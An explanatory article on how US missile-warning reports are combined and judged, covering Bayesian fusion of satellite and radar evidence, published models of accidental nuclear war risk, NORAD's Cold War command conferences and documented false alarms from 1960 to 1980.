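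Suppose the lower threshold raises the radar's detection probability from 0.95 to 0.98 and its false-report probability from 0.001 to 0.02. The likelihood ratio of its report falls from 950 to 49, and the probability of an attack after both reports falls from 47 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Lowering the threshold may still be sensible if the people or software that combine the reports use the lower ratio. If they treat the cued report as equal to one the radar would have made unprompted, they will overestimate the probability of an attack. Operators can be cued too. Someone who has just heard about a satellite detection may accept a faint echo that they would otherwise dismiss.

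Software can also create a false confirmation by matching two unrelated detections. The example has treated any two reports in the same half-hour as a match. If the launch points and times must also agree so closely that only one unrelated pair in 20 would pass, coincidental matches become 20 times rarer. Two independent reports then give a 95 per cent probability of an attack, provided that real pairs still pass. Loose matching criteria remove this benefit, especially when a radar is tracking thousands of objects and one of them is likely to be near a false infrared detection.

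A test that is too strict could reject a real pair of reports because their positions differ slightly. Even a strict test gives almost no protection against false reports with a common cause, since a simulated attack can produce two reports that agree perfectly.

### Counting one observation twice

Discarding duplicate copies of a report is easy while the report is still a separate message. It becomes harder once a computer has used the report to update a track, a running estimate of an object's position and speed, because the track may not record which observations went into it.

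Suppose a satellite report goes into one track and also starts a second track at a radar site, but the radar adds no useful evidence. If a computer later combines the tracks as though they were independent, it multiplies the odds by 950 twice. The calculated probability of an attack is again 47 per cent, but it should be 0.1 per cent because there has been only one report.

The formula for avoiding this divides out the shared information:

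p(x | A ∪ B) ∝ p(x | A) × p(x | B) ÷ p(x | A ∩ B)

Here x is the thing being estimated, A and B are the sets of observations used to form the two tracks, A ∪ B is all the observations, each counted once, and A ∩ B is the observations the tracks share. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula holds if the unshared observations are conditionally independent.

The same formula works with the odds of an attack. In the example, 0.00095 × 0.00095 ÷ 0.00095 gives 0.00095, as it should. If the tracks share no observations, the divisor is the prior odds, because both tracks already include them.

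Using the formula requires knowing what information the tracks share. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020), on sensor networks that follow moving targets, says that tracking and removing this common information usually takes a lot of computation. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), an exact solution requires knowing where each new piece of information came from, and ignoring the overlap eventually makes the whole network overconfident and wrong. Specialists call this problem rumour propagation or data incest.

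When that record is missing, the most common approximate remedy is covariance intersection, according to *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021). A covariance describes the uncertainty in an estimate, and its inverse measures the information the estimate contains. Independent estimates can simply have their information added. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead, as *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) sets out:

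combined information = ω × information in A + (1 − ω) × information in B

The software sets the weight ω to the value between 0 and 1 that minimises a measure of the combined uncertainty. The combined position is also a weighted average, with more weight on the more precise estimate.

If two tracks each locate a missile to within 10 kilometres, treating them as independent reduces the uncertainty to about 7 kilometres. Covariance intersection leaves it at 10, which is correct if both tracks come from the same observation. The method can still give a better overall estimate than either track when each is more accurate in a different direction. If one is accurate to 1 kilometre north to south and 10 kilometres east to west, and the other is the reverse, weighting them equally gives an accuracy of about 1.4 kilometres in both directions.

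This caution often makes the result overstate the uncertainty. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) shows that knowing which parts of the estimates are independent allows a tighter result. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for completely unknown correlation as mature, but researchers are still working on cases where the correlation is partly known.

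The drawback is greater when the question is whether an attack is happening. The corresponding rule for probabilities takes a weighted geometric mean, which can never exceed the larger of the two values. Two reports that each give odds of 0.00095 would still give 0.00095 together, even if they came from independent sensors. The rule therefore prevents both false and real confirmation. To benefit from a second sensor, the people who combine the reports need evidence that the reports are at least partly independent.

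### What the published risk models assume

Several researchers have estimated the risk that a false alarm will cause a nuclear launch. Three of their models use NORAD's figures for the late 1970s and early 1980s. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD called between 43 and 255 conferences a year to evaluate possible threats. Only six alarms in those seven years led to the more senior threat assessment conference, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980.

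Marsh counted only those six as false alarms and rounded the rate to one a year. The calculation treats false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. Under the two-sensor rule, an accidental launch requires two false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allows for carrying out a launch order. If a missile's flight takes 30 minutes, the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. Dividing 27 by the 525,600 minutes in a year gives a probability of about 0.00005, or one pair in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is about 58,400 years. If one sensor were enough, the expected wait could be as short as one year.

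Marsh regards 19,467 years as a lower bound, partly because the calculation includes pairs of false alarms from the same family of sensors. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that false alarms in the two families are independent. If one false alarm in 20 affected both families, a double alarm would occur about every 20 years.

The six incidents are also weak evidence about independent sensor errors. Marsh writes that in each case the sensor site had no launch on its display, which suggests that the faults were in equipment further along the chain. At least one incident was an exception. According to the National Security Archive, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile on 3 October 1979. For the other incidents, if Marsh's account is right, the model uses the frequency of faults further along the chain to estimate how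 often two sensors would fail separately.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, came to a much more alarming conclusion, that in a long crisis in which the superpowers had adopted launch-on-warning, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. The danger in their model comes from alarms that operators fail to resolve before the time to decide runs out. Since launch-on-warning needs only one kind of sensor, independence between sensors offers no protection.

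Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. This choice greatly affects the results, because there were up to 255 such conferences a year, compared with about one threat assessment conference. Counting them all is much easier to defend in a crisis, if leaders would then act on any unresolved alarm, than in peacetime.

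Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, extended this work to estimate the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, and modelled the alarms as Poisson processes. They assumed that the chance of a US-Russian crisis is most likely 2 per cent a year and at most 6 per cent, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They had no suitable case for estimating how likely leaders would be to launch on a serious false alarm in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

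They then ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The mean probability of an inadvertent launch was 2 per cent a year and the median was 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm periods, the mean fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

The crisis estimate depends heavily on how quickly operators resolve alarms. Barrett and colleagues give the probability that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out as e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time to resolve an alarm. Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. For an apparent intercontinental attack on the United States under launch-on-warning, their most likely decision time is 20.25 minutes, which leaves 0.3 per cent of alarms unresolved. For an apparent submarine attack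 it is 3.25 minutes, which leaves about 40 per cent unresolved. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would produce about 21 alarms, so the estimate also depends heavily on which kind of attack they resemble.

Barrett and colleagues treat the model's inputs as uncorrelated except where one event is a condition for another, and they include no separate term for sensor errors that share a cause. They take the rate of threat assessment conferences directly from NORAD's record, but they describe these conferences as held when a second sensor system supports the first. If that description were right, two sensor systems would have falsely agreed six times in seven years. But Marsh's account and the Mount Hebo case suggest that most of the conferences followed alarms that no second kind of sensor had confirmed.

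In calm periods, the model compensates for this by giving a threat assessment conference only a small chance of leading to the final conference with the president. Barrett and colleagues estimate that chance from the lack of past cases. After n conferences with no escalation, their method gives an average chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) that the next conference escalates. This works out at an estimated rate of about one escalation per 37 years, the length of the period they consider, almost regardless of how many conferences took place. Multiplying that rate by their average one-in-three chance of a launch gives 0.9 per cent a year, close to the calm-period half of their mean estimate. That half therefore mostly reflects how little 37 years without an escalation can prove, and we can learn little about the sensors from it.

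In the article's model, a single unresolved alarm is enough during a crisis. The article's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) cites Bruce Blair, who wrote about nuclear command systems, as saying that NORAD gave satellites, radars and intelligence equal weight and needed only two of the three for high confidence. Blair also wrote that NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack. If so, one fault that silenced a radar and generated a false satellite report could supply both required indications.

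| Model | What could lead to a launch | Dependence between sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Two overlapping false alarms in peacetime | Assumes independence | Once in 19,467 years or longer |
| Wallace and colleagues | One severe false alarm in a long crisis | No second sensor required | About 50 per cent per crisis |
| Barrett and colleagues | A serious false alarm in calm or crisis, or one unresolved alarm in a crisis | No common-cause term | Mean of 1 to 2 per cent a year |

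The second and third results differ less than they appear to. If a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year and a 50 per cent chance of producing a severe false alarm, the annual risk of such an alarm is 1 per cent. If leaders launched in half of those cases, the annual risk of a launch would be 0.5 per cent, compared with the crisis-only mean of 1 per cent in the later model. Marsh gets a far lower estimate by requiring two false alarms and assuming they are independent.

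We cannot tell which estimate is right from the fact that no accidental nuclear war has happened. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only annual probabilities above 8 per cent.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2018) describes a better model, which updates the probability of an attack using signals that may be independent or correlated. Applying it to missile warning would require data on how often satellites and radars make false reports at the same time. But as of 2013, NORAD had not released even its overall false alarm rates since the mid-1980s (Barrett et al., 2013).

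## How the command conferences judge a warning

During the Cold War, officers at the US command posts judged missile reports in three kinds of telephone conference, each with more senior members than the one before. The table follows the accounts of Marsh and of Hart and Goldwater.

| Conference | Who joined | What they had to settle | What moved it to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four main command posts | Whether the data showed a possible threat to North America | NORAD's commander judged that they did |
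| Threat assessment | Those officers and more senior ones, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The nature and size of the threat, and how to protect US forces | NORAD's confidence assessment |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | How to respond | None, as this was the last stage |

The four posts were those of NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles) and the Pentagon, plus the Pentagon's alternate in Maryland. The duty officer at any of them could open a missile display conference. Marsh writes that the NORAD commander called the threat assessment conference, but in practice the Pentagon's centre often set it up. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon duty officer convened both conferences, although it was still up to NORAD's commander to say whether there was a threat.

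A White House table from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, shows when the president would join a conference. A communications officer at the White House took part in a threat assessment conference, but the president did not. A missile attack conference could start before the president joined. It began with the national security adviser, and the senior person on the line could add the president without anyone's clearance.

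Nobody has ever called a missile attack conference, as far as the public record shows. President Carter took part in a rehearsal called Ivory Item, which simulated an attack by intercontinental missiles. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, told the National Security Archive that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter did not know who most of them were.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also specified who would join several other conferences, including NUCFLASH, which dealt with accidental, unauthorised or unexplained launches and detonations. Under the 1977 procedures, the defence secretary or the national security adviser could bring the president directly into NUCFLASH. The president could therefore learn of a single unexplained missile without a NORAD confidence assessment.

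### What a conference set in motion

A conference could also set off military precautions. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened to one on the evening of 14 March 1980. He recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom 1980) that SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference opened. The president's airborne command post began to roll as the conference opened. In June 1980 the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the routine for a threat assessment conference, even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

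Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to send its crews to their bombers in June 1980, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. They also wanted one commander to assess attacks and another to manage the response. Everyone they asked agreed that the two jobs should stay separate, but Hart and Goldwater found little or no formal study of the question.

Marsh allows two minutes for a missile display conference if the officers agree readily, and about one minute for each of the other conferences. Much of this time overlaps with the wait for radar. In an attack by intercontinental missiles, the president's decision time would be 20.5 minutes if the conferences went ahead without radar, or 17.5 minutes if NORAD waited for a late radar detection. In an attack from submarines, Marsh thinks each conference might have to finish in 30 seconds.

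Real threat assessment conferences took longer. One in June 1978 lasted seven minutes and the one in March 1980 lasted five. NORAD could have escalated at any point during them, so their length does not show how long word of a real attack would take to reach the president. Even so, sorting out a false or harmless report could use up all the time available in a submarine attack. After a false report of a submarine-launched missile in October 1979, Odom told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use the remaining "four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

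### Calling the sensor site

When NORAD's staff telephoned a sensor site, the crew could say whether their own display showed the same launch. Operators at the coastal Pave Paws radars also told NORAD how confident they were in their reports, according to Cammarota's article in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

If the site's display showed no launch, NORAD's staff looked for a fault in the equipment between the sensor and their own screens. If the site's launch and impact points closely matched NORAD's, the commander had at least low confidence in the warning and called a threat assessment conference.

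The call tests only whether the command centre has received what the sensor reported. A crew whose radar has mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile will confirm the false warning, because their display also shows a launch.

There were at least two exceptions to Marsh's claim that the site had no launch on its display in any of the six false alarms, so the telephone call is a less complete safeguard than the claim suggests. One was the Mount Hebo radar's error of October 1979. Hart and Goldwater also list the conference of March 1980, which followed real launches, when Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's "fan", the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference closed once NORAD had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Of the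 four conferences in 1979 and 1980, only those of November 1979 and June 1980 clearly began in NORAD's own equipment.

The conferences can also check whether the sensors reported in the expected order. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described a threat assessment conference caused by a computer error in the PARCS radar system in North Dakota. PARCS is one of the last sensors an incoming missile would reach. Odom wrote that this made an attack very unlikely from the start, presumably because the satellites and northern radars should have detected it first. Marsh notes that if the predicted impact time passes and nothing lands, there was probably no launch.

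A false alarm also affects how officers judge the next warning. Marsh expects a commander who has just dismissed one alarm to see a second as more evidence of a faulty system. This is reasonable if the equipment is failing, but the commander would also disbelieve warnings of a real attack that began soon afterwards. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers who handled the June 1980 errors so well could have coped with a real attack that followed stray data.

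### What "high confidence" meant

According to Marsh, NORAD's commander graded a warning either low or high. The high grade applied if the ground stations reported "a confirmation by more than one family of sensors".

The 1977 White House procedures also included a medium grade but did not define it. An assessment of "medium or high" immediately turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference. This helps resolve the inconsistency in Marsh's thesis about whether the last conference required high confidence. At least in 1977, it did not, so NORAD could bring in the president on a medium-confidence warning.

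Barrett, Baum and Hostetler later gave a stricter condition for high confidence. In *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), they write that NORAD reported high confidence only if more than one ground-based radar system confirmed the launch, and low confidence otherwise. They cite the page of Marsh's thesis that refers to more than one family of sensors.

The appendix misstates Marsh's clear wording, possibly because of the phrase "ground stations." In the thesis, ground stations include the sites that process satellite data, so a report from a ground station need not come from a radar. Elsewhere, Marsh ties high confidence to dual phenomenology, so one satellite and one radar were enough for high confidence.

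The difference would matter in an attack. If NORAD had needed a satellite and two radar systems for high confidence, it might have had to wait for PARCS, which detects intercontinental missiles only near the end of their flight. High confidence would then have come too late to be of much use. The error does not appear to affect the article's risk estimates, because the model does not use the number of radars that confirmed each alarm.

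Neither Marsh nor the White House table gave a probability for any of these grades. "High confidence" described the kind of evidence NORAD had received, and the people on the call had to judge for themselves how likely an attack was.

### How often the conferences met

Marsh obtained yearly conference totals from the Air Force's Space Command in a February 1984 letter. The totals separate routine display conferences, which dealt with harmless events and changes to the sensors, from conferences that evaluated possible threats.

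| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

About one in 167 of the conferences on possible threats led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

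The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors that needed testing and calibration, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference. The figures do not show how much each contributed, so the rise is not good evidence that the system was becoming less reliable.

The number of threat assessment conferences is also an uncertain measure of how often the system went wrong. In a memo of 21 June 1978, Odom called that day's conference the third of the year, but Space Command counted only two for the whole of 1978. The White House and Space Command may have used different definitions, or one of them may have miscounted. If Odom was right, there were at least seven such conferences in the period.

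Officers could also respond to the same fault in different ways. On 3 June 1980, after the command posts had concluded that the data were false, the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Three days later the computers generated almost identical false data. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the officers dealt with them without a threat assessment conference.

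NORAD then changed its practice. Marsh writes that by 1985 the commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm the launch. The zeros from 1981 onwards may therefore partly reflect a higher threshold for calling the conference, not just fewer errors.

Hayes found no comparable public figures for recent years. He cites a typical count of six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites, while hundreds may be fired in a day during a war. Crews clearly have more launches to assess than they used to, but the public can't tell how many reach a senior conference.

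### The conferences since the Cold War

By 2011 the conference names had changed. STRATCOM's instruction SI 534-16 refers to National Event and National Threat conferences. The names suggest that the first replaced the missile display conference and the second the threat assessment conference, but Hayes's account of the instruction does not list their members or triggers.

The Missile and Space Domain, a team in NORAD's command centre, matches the reports to one another, works out the characteristics of the attack and makes a recommendation based on all sources. NORAD's commander then assesses the event and warns the US and Canadian governments. If NORAD or another command cannot make its assessment, STRATCOM's commander takes over.

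STRATCOM also requires a separate assessment of every nuclear detonation, even if earlier missile events or detonations were "assessed as YES." This wording suggests that a yes-or-no assessment had replaced the grades of confidence or was used alongside them. The public text does not explain what evidence officers need for a "yes."

More is publicly known about the conference for theater warning of shorter-range missiles. The unit that first detects a launch opens the line and reports the country it came from, whether there was one missile or several, and sometimes the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center then decides whether the report is real, gives a summary that includes the worst case, and asks the main recipients to confirm they heard it. If someone does not answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard" and moves on. STRATCOM expects some users to drop out during a real event because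 they have more urgent work. Absences could do more harm in the strategic conferences, where the NORAD commander's assessment goes to the president.

### Bruce Blair's account

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and critic of launch-on-warning, described a two-of-three rule. NORAD "in effect" gave satellites, radars and intelligence equal weight, and needed positive indications from two of them for high confidence. The rule matters most in a crisis, when intelligence would already be positive and a single sensor could supply the second indication. Blair warned in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* that a false alarm from that sensor might convince NORAD that an attack had begun.

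He explained that NORAD would count the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a positive indication because it feared sabotage and jamming. Barrett and colleagues, who quote these passages, conclude that a crisis and a lost sensor would be enough for high confidence, even if no sensor had detected a missile.

Other published accounts neither confirm nor disprove this rule. In Marsh's account, high confidence requires two families of sensors, and intelligence does not count as one. Even if NORAD's intelligence office has given notice of a test, the conference treats the launch as an unknown threat until the predicted impact point shows that it is harmless. The conference therefore could not dismiss a warning on intelligence alone, whereas in Blair's account intelligence could help to confirm one. Both accounts could be correct, because Marsh's analysis assumes peacetime and the most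 important part of Blair's concerns a crisis.

Cammarota's examples of sources that could verify a satellite detection were all radars, which fits Marsh's account better. His exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence" allows a high-confidence warning from one sensor, but he did not mention intelligence or a crisis. Hart and Goldwater also describe only satellites and radars as the two steps of detection.

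SI 534-16 dates from long after the period Blair described. In the parts Hayes quotes, STRATCOM bases its measure of dual phenomenology on infrared and radar coverage alone. It includes intelligence in NORAD's threat assessment, but without a fixed weight. For the theater system, it requires crews to report the cause of an outage and when they expect to fix it. None of the quoted passages treats a lost sensor as a sign of attack.

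Russian practice makes Blair's account more plausible. Barrett and colleagues cite *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book edited by Pavel Podvig, as reporting that the satellite signal may matter less once Russian forces are on high alert, and that in a crisis Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider a nuclear strike if an enemy attacks key parts of the warning system. Planners in both countries had reason to fear that an attack would begin with strikes on the sensors. However, an identified attack on a radar is much stronger evidence than an unexplained outage.

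Blair's book is the only public source for the two-of-three rule. Blair knew the command system well and drew on discussions with many US and Russian experts, so his account deserves to be taken seriously. But his phrase "in effect" suggests that he may have been describing how NORAD behaved rather than quoting a written formula.

### Testing the two-of-three rule

Bayes' rule can show what such a rule would do to the meaning of high confidence. Suppose that in a crisis the probability of an attack in a given half-hour is one in 10,000, or 100 times the calm-period figure used earlier. One sensor then reports a launch, with the same likelihood ratio of 950 as before:

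0.0001 × 950 = 0.095

At these odds, the warning has about a 9 per cent chance of being real, but under the two-of-three rule NORAD would still report high confidence in it.

The table compares this with two sensors. The second row uses the earlier assumption that 5 per cent of each sensor's false reports have a common cause.

| Evidence for high confidence | Probability of attack in a calm period | Probability of attack in a crisis |
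|---|---|---|
| Satellite and radar, independent errors | 47 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Satellite and radar, some shared errors | 1.7 per cent | 64 per cent |
| One sensor and intelligence | Does not apply | 9 per cent |

The rule has some merit because the crisis itself is useful information. If the sensors share some of their errors, one sensor's report in this crisis is stronger evidence of an attack than two reports in a calm period. But within the same crisis, "high confidence" could mean a 9 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of attack, and a president who heard only the grade could not tell which.

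For intelligence to carry the same weight as a sensor in this example, it would have to multiply the odds of an attack by 950, raising the probability for each half-hour from one in a million to about one in 1,000. If the probability stayed at that level through a 30-day crisis, the chance of an attack at some point would be about 75 per cent. At one in 10,000 per half-hour, it would be about 13 per cent, which is already a very dangerous crisis. General signs of tension can hardly justify a figure of one in 1,000, though intelligence that an attack was planned for a particular night might.

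### What a lost sensor shows

Losing a sensor is evidence of an attack if outages are more likely during an attack than at other times. An enemy might well begin an attack by jamming or sabotaging a radar, so NORAD had good reason to consider whether an outage was hostile. But equipment also fails for ordinary reasons, which limits the strength of this evidence.

Barrett and colleagues treat unresolved display conferences as an example of sensor outages, partly because Blair gives similar rates and durations for outages. If outages were as common as the 255 display conferences on possible threats in 1983, one would occur about every 69 half-hours. The likelihood ratio would then be at most 69, even if every attack began with an outage. In the crisis example, an outage would raise the probability of an attack from 0.01 per cent to at most 0.7 per cent. On Blair's account, that could still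 be enough for high confidence.

Outages that crews cannot explain are rarer than outages in general, so they are better evidence of an attack. If only one in ten outages were unexplained, the maximum ratio would be about 690 and the probability could reach 6 per cent. This assumes that every attack begins with an unexplained outage. If only one in five attacks did, the probability would be a little over 1 per cent.

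A failed radar also differs from a working one that detects nothing. In the earlier example, if a working radar reported nothing when a missile should have been in view, the odds of an attack fell by a factor of about 20. A failed radar can't give the commander this evidence against an attack. If the crew knows that a power cut caused the failure, the odds should not change. A commander who treats every unexplained failure as a detection is counting missing evidence as a second confirmation.

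### Using intelligence twice

Before any sensor reports an attack, intelligence can raise officers' estimate of how likely one is. It can also serve as confirmation, as in Blair's account, where officers count it alongside a sensor's report. Barrett and colleagues describe both uses, comparing strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior and then quoting Blair on the two-of-three rule.

Either use can be correct, but the same intelligence must not count twice. In the example, the intelligence raises the probability of an attack from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the sensor's report then raises it to 9 per cent. If the commander treats the intelligence as fresh confirmation and multiplies the odds by 100 again, the probability rises to about 90 per cent, and a warning that is probably false looks very likely to be true.

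This mistake is easy to make when several people share the judgment. Sensor crews in a crisis may accept a doubtful signal because they expect an attack. NORAD's commander may then cite the crisis as a reason for high confidence, and the president, who has read the same intelligence, may count the crisis again. Marsh warns that the opposite can happen in peacetime, when a surprise attack is so hard to imagine that operators may hesitate over a real one.

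The false alarm itself could also produce new intelligence. Marsh describes a model by Bernard Bereanu in which a US false alarm automatically triggers the US launch system, then the Soviet warning system and finally a Soviet launch. Marsh rejects the model because people make the decisions at each step. A weaker version of the loop does not need automatic launches. If a false alarm led SAC to prepare its bombers, Soviet forces might notice and raise their own readiness, and US intelligence might report this as preparation for an attack. The report would be accurate but not independent of the sensor's error.

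## What past false alarms show

The best-documented false alarms began at different points in the warning chain. In October 1960, October 1979 and September 1983, a sensor reported missiles that did not exist. In November 1979 and in May and June 1980, the sensors worked properly and the errors arose in NORAD's computers and communications equipment. In March 1980 and January 1995, sensors detected real rockets, and officers had to work out whether they were part of an attack.

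| Incident | Where the error began | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar, misled by the Moon | Unclear | Short, but not recorded exactly |
| Mount Hebo, 3 October 1979 | Radar, cause disputed | No track on a second radar, and the impact time was passing | Minutes |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | NORAD's computers | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Six to eight minutes |
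| Kuril Islands, 14 March 1980 | Predicted impact area of a real missile | The missiles landed in Kamchatka | Five minutes |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Equipment that sent out NORAD's messages | Sensors had detected nothing, and the screens disagreed | Minutes to recognise, 32 to close the conference |
| NORAD, 6 June 1980 | The same equipment | The same evidence | About three minutes to judge, 17 to end the bomber alert |
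| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Satellite, misled by sunlight | The duty officer's judgement | Minutes |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Russian assessment of a real rocket | Its path led away from Russia | Minutes |

### When one sensor was wrong

On 5 October 1960 an early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that dozens of Soviet missiles were heading for North America. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, NORAD went to its highest level of alert before officials worked out that the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the mistake as quickly understood, but neither account explains who spotted it or how. The United States had no infrared satellites watching for missile launches in 1960, so officers could not check the radar against a different kind of sensor.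 They did have the reassurance that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

The satellites were in service by October 1979, but Colonel Odom did not mention them when he described the Mount Hebo alarm to Brzezinski. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom thought the Pentagon duty officer should technically have called NUCFLASH, the conference for unexplained launches. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

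In this case, the check therefore came from another radar and the passage of time. The satellites should have provided a faster check, because they would have detected a real launch several minutes earlier.

Odom also heard NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system". This probably meant that the equipment was working, not that an attack was likely, but the two are easy to confuse in a phone call at four in the morning. A working radar can still misidentify an object. Odom recalled that a few weeks earlier the PARCS radar had reported a high-confidence track that was accurate, but the object was falling out of orbit and was not a missile.

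The cause of the Mount Hebo alarm is less certain than later reports suggest. Hart and Goldwater attributed it to a rocket body close to re-entering the atmosphere. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators had found no malfunction and that further work had made a falling Soviet object look less probable. He added that the radar's software should have recognised such an object anyway, and he thought the cause might never be known. The senators may have had later findings, but they did not describe any.

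Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* attributes the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 to satellites that registered reflected sunlight as the launch of an intercontinental missile. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw one apparent launch and then four more, and reported a false alarm. He later told interviewers that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Soviet radars never detected a missile, but they could only confirm Petrov's judgement after he had made it, because missiles from the United States would have been below the radars' horizon for many minutes.

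### Exercise data on the live system

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation, intended for President Carter, that a simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise it as false, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

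Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. Officers at NORAD began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no submarine missiles. Staff also contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

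Brown told Carter that the conference had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment. The two figures may have different starting points or refer to different decisions. Either time is fast given that the system had just shown its operators a convincing attack, but six minutes is half the flight time of the submarine-launched missile in Marsh's example.

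Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote that nobody had raised their alert level, while Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Gulf News cites a *New York Times* report of a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown wanted to show that the system had worked, but he was writing in secret to a president who could check his account, so "full alert" is probably an exaggeration.

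According to the National Security Archive, a simulated attack that was part of the software used to test NORAD's computers passed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. The Archive calls the popular explanation, that a technician loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. In March 1980, after four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the fault. In the letter, which the Archive has published, he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

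### False numbers in NORAD's messages

The next failure was in the messages NORAD sent to other command posts after analysing the sensor data. To test its circuits, NORAD constantly sent these posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In May and June 1980, the device that assembled the messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and the posts' screens displayed the resulting numbers as missiles.

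Brown gave Carter the timings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. On 3 June, it showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles reported by BMEWS, the chain of northern radars. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

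When SAC telephoned NORAD, NORAD's staff said they had no sign of a launch. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD could not tell before this incident what its equipment was sending to the other posts.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Air Force personnel gave the senators three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the posts were seeing very different things. But the conference did not close until 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

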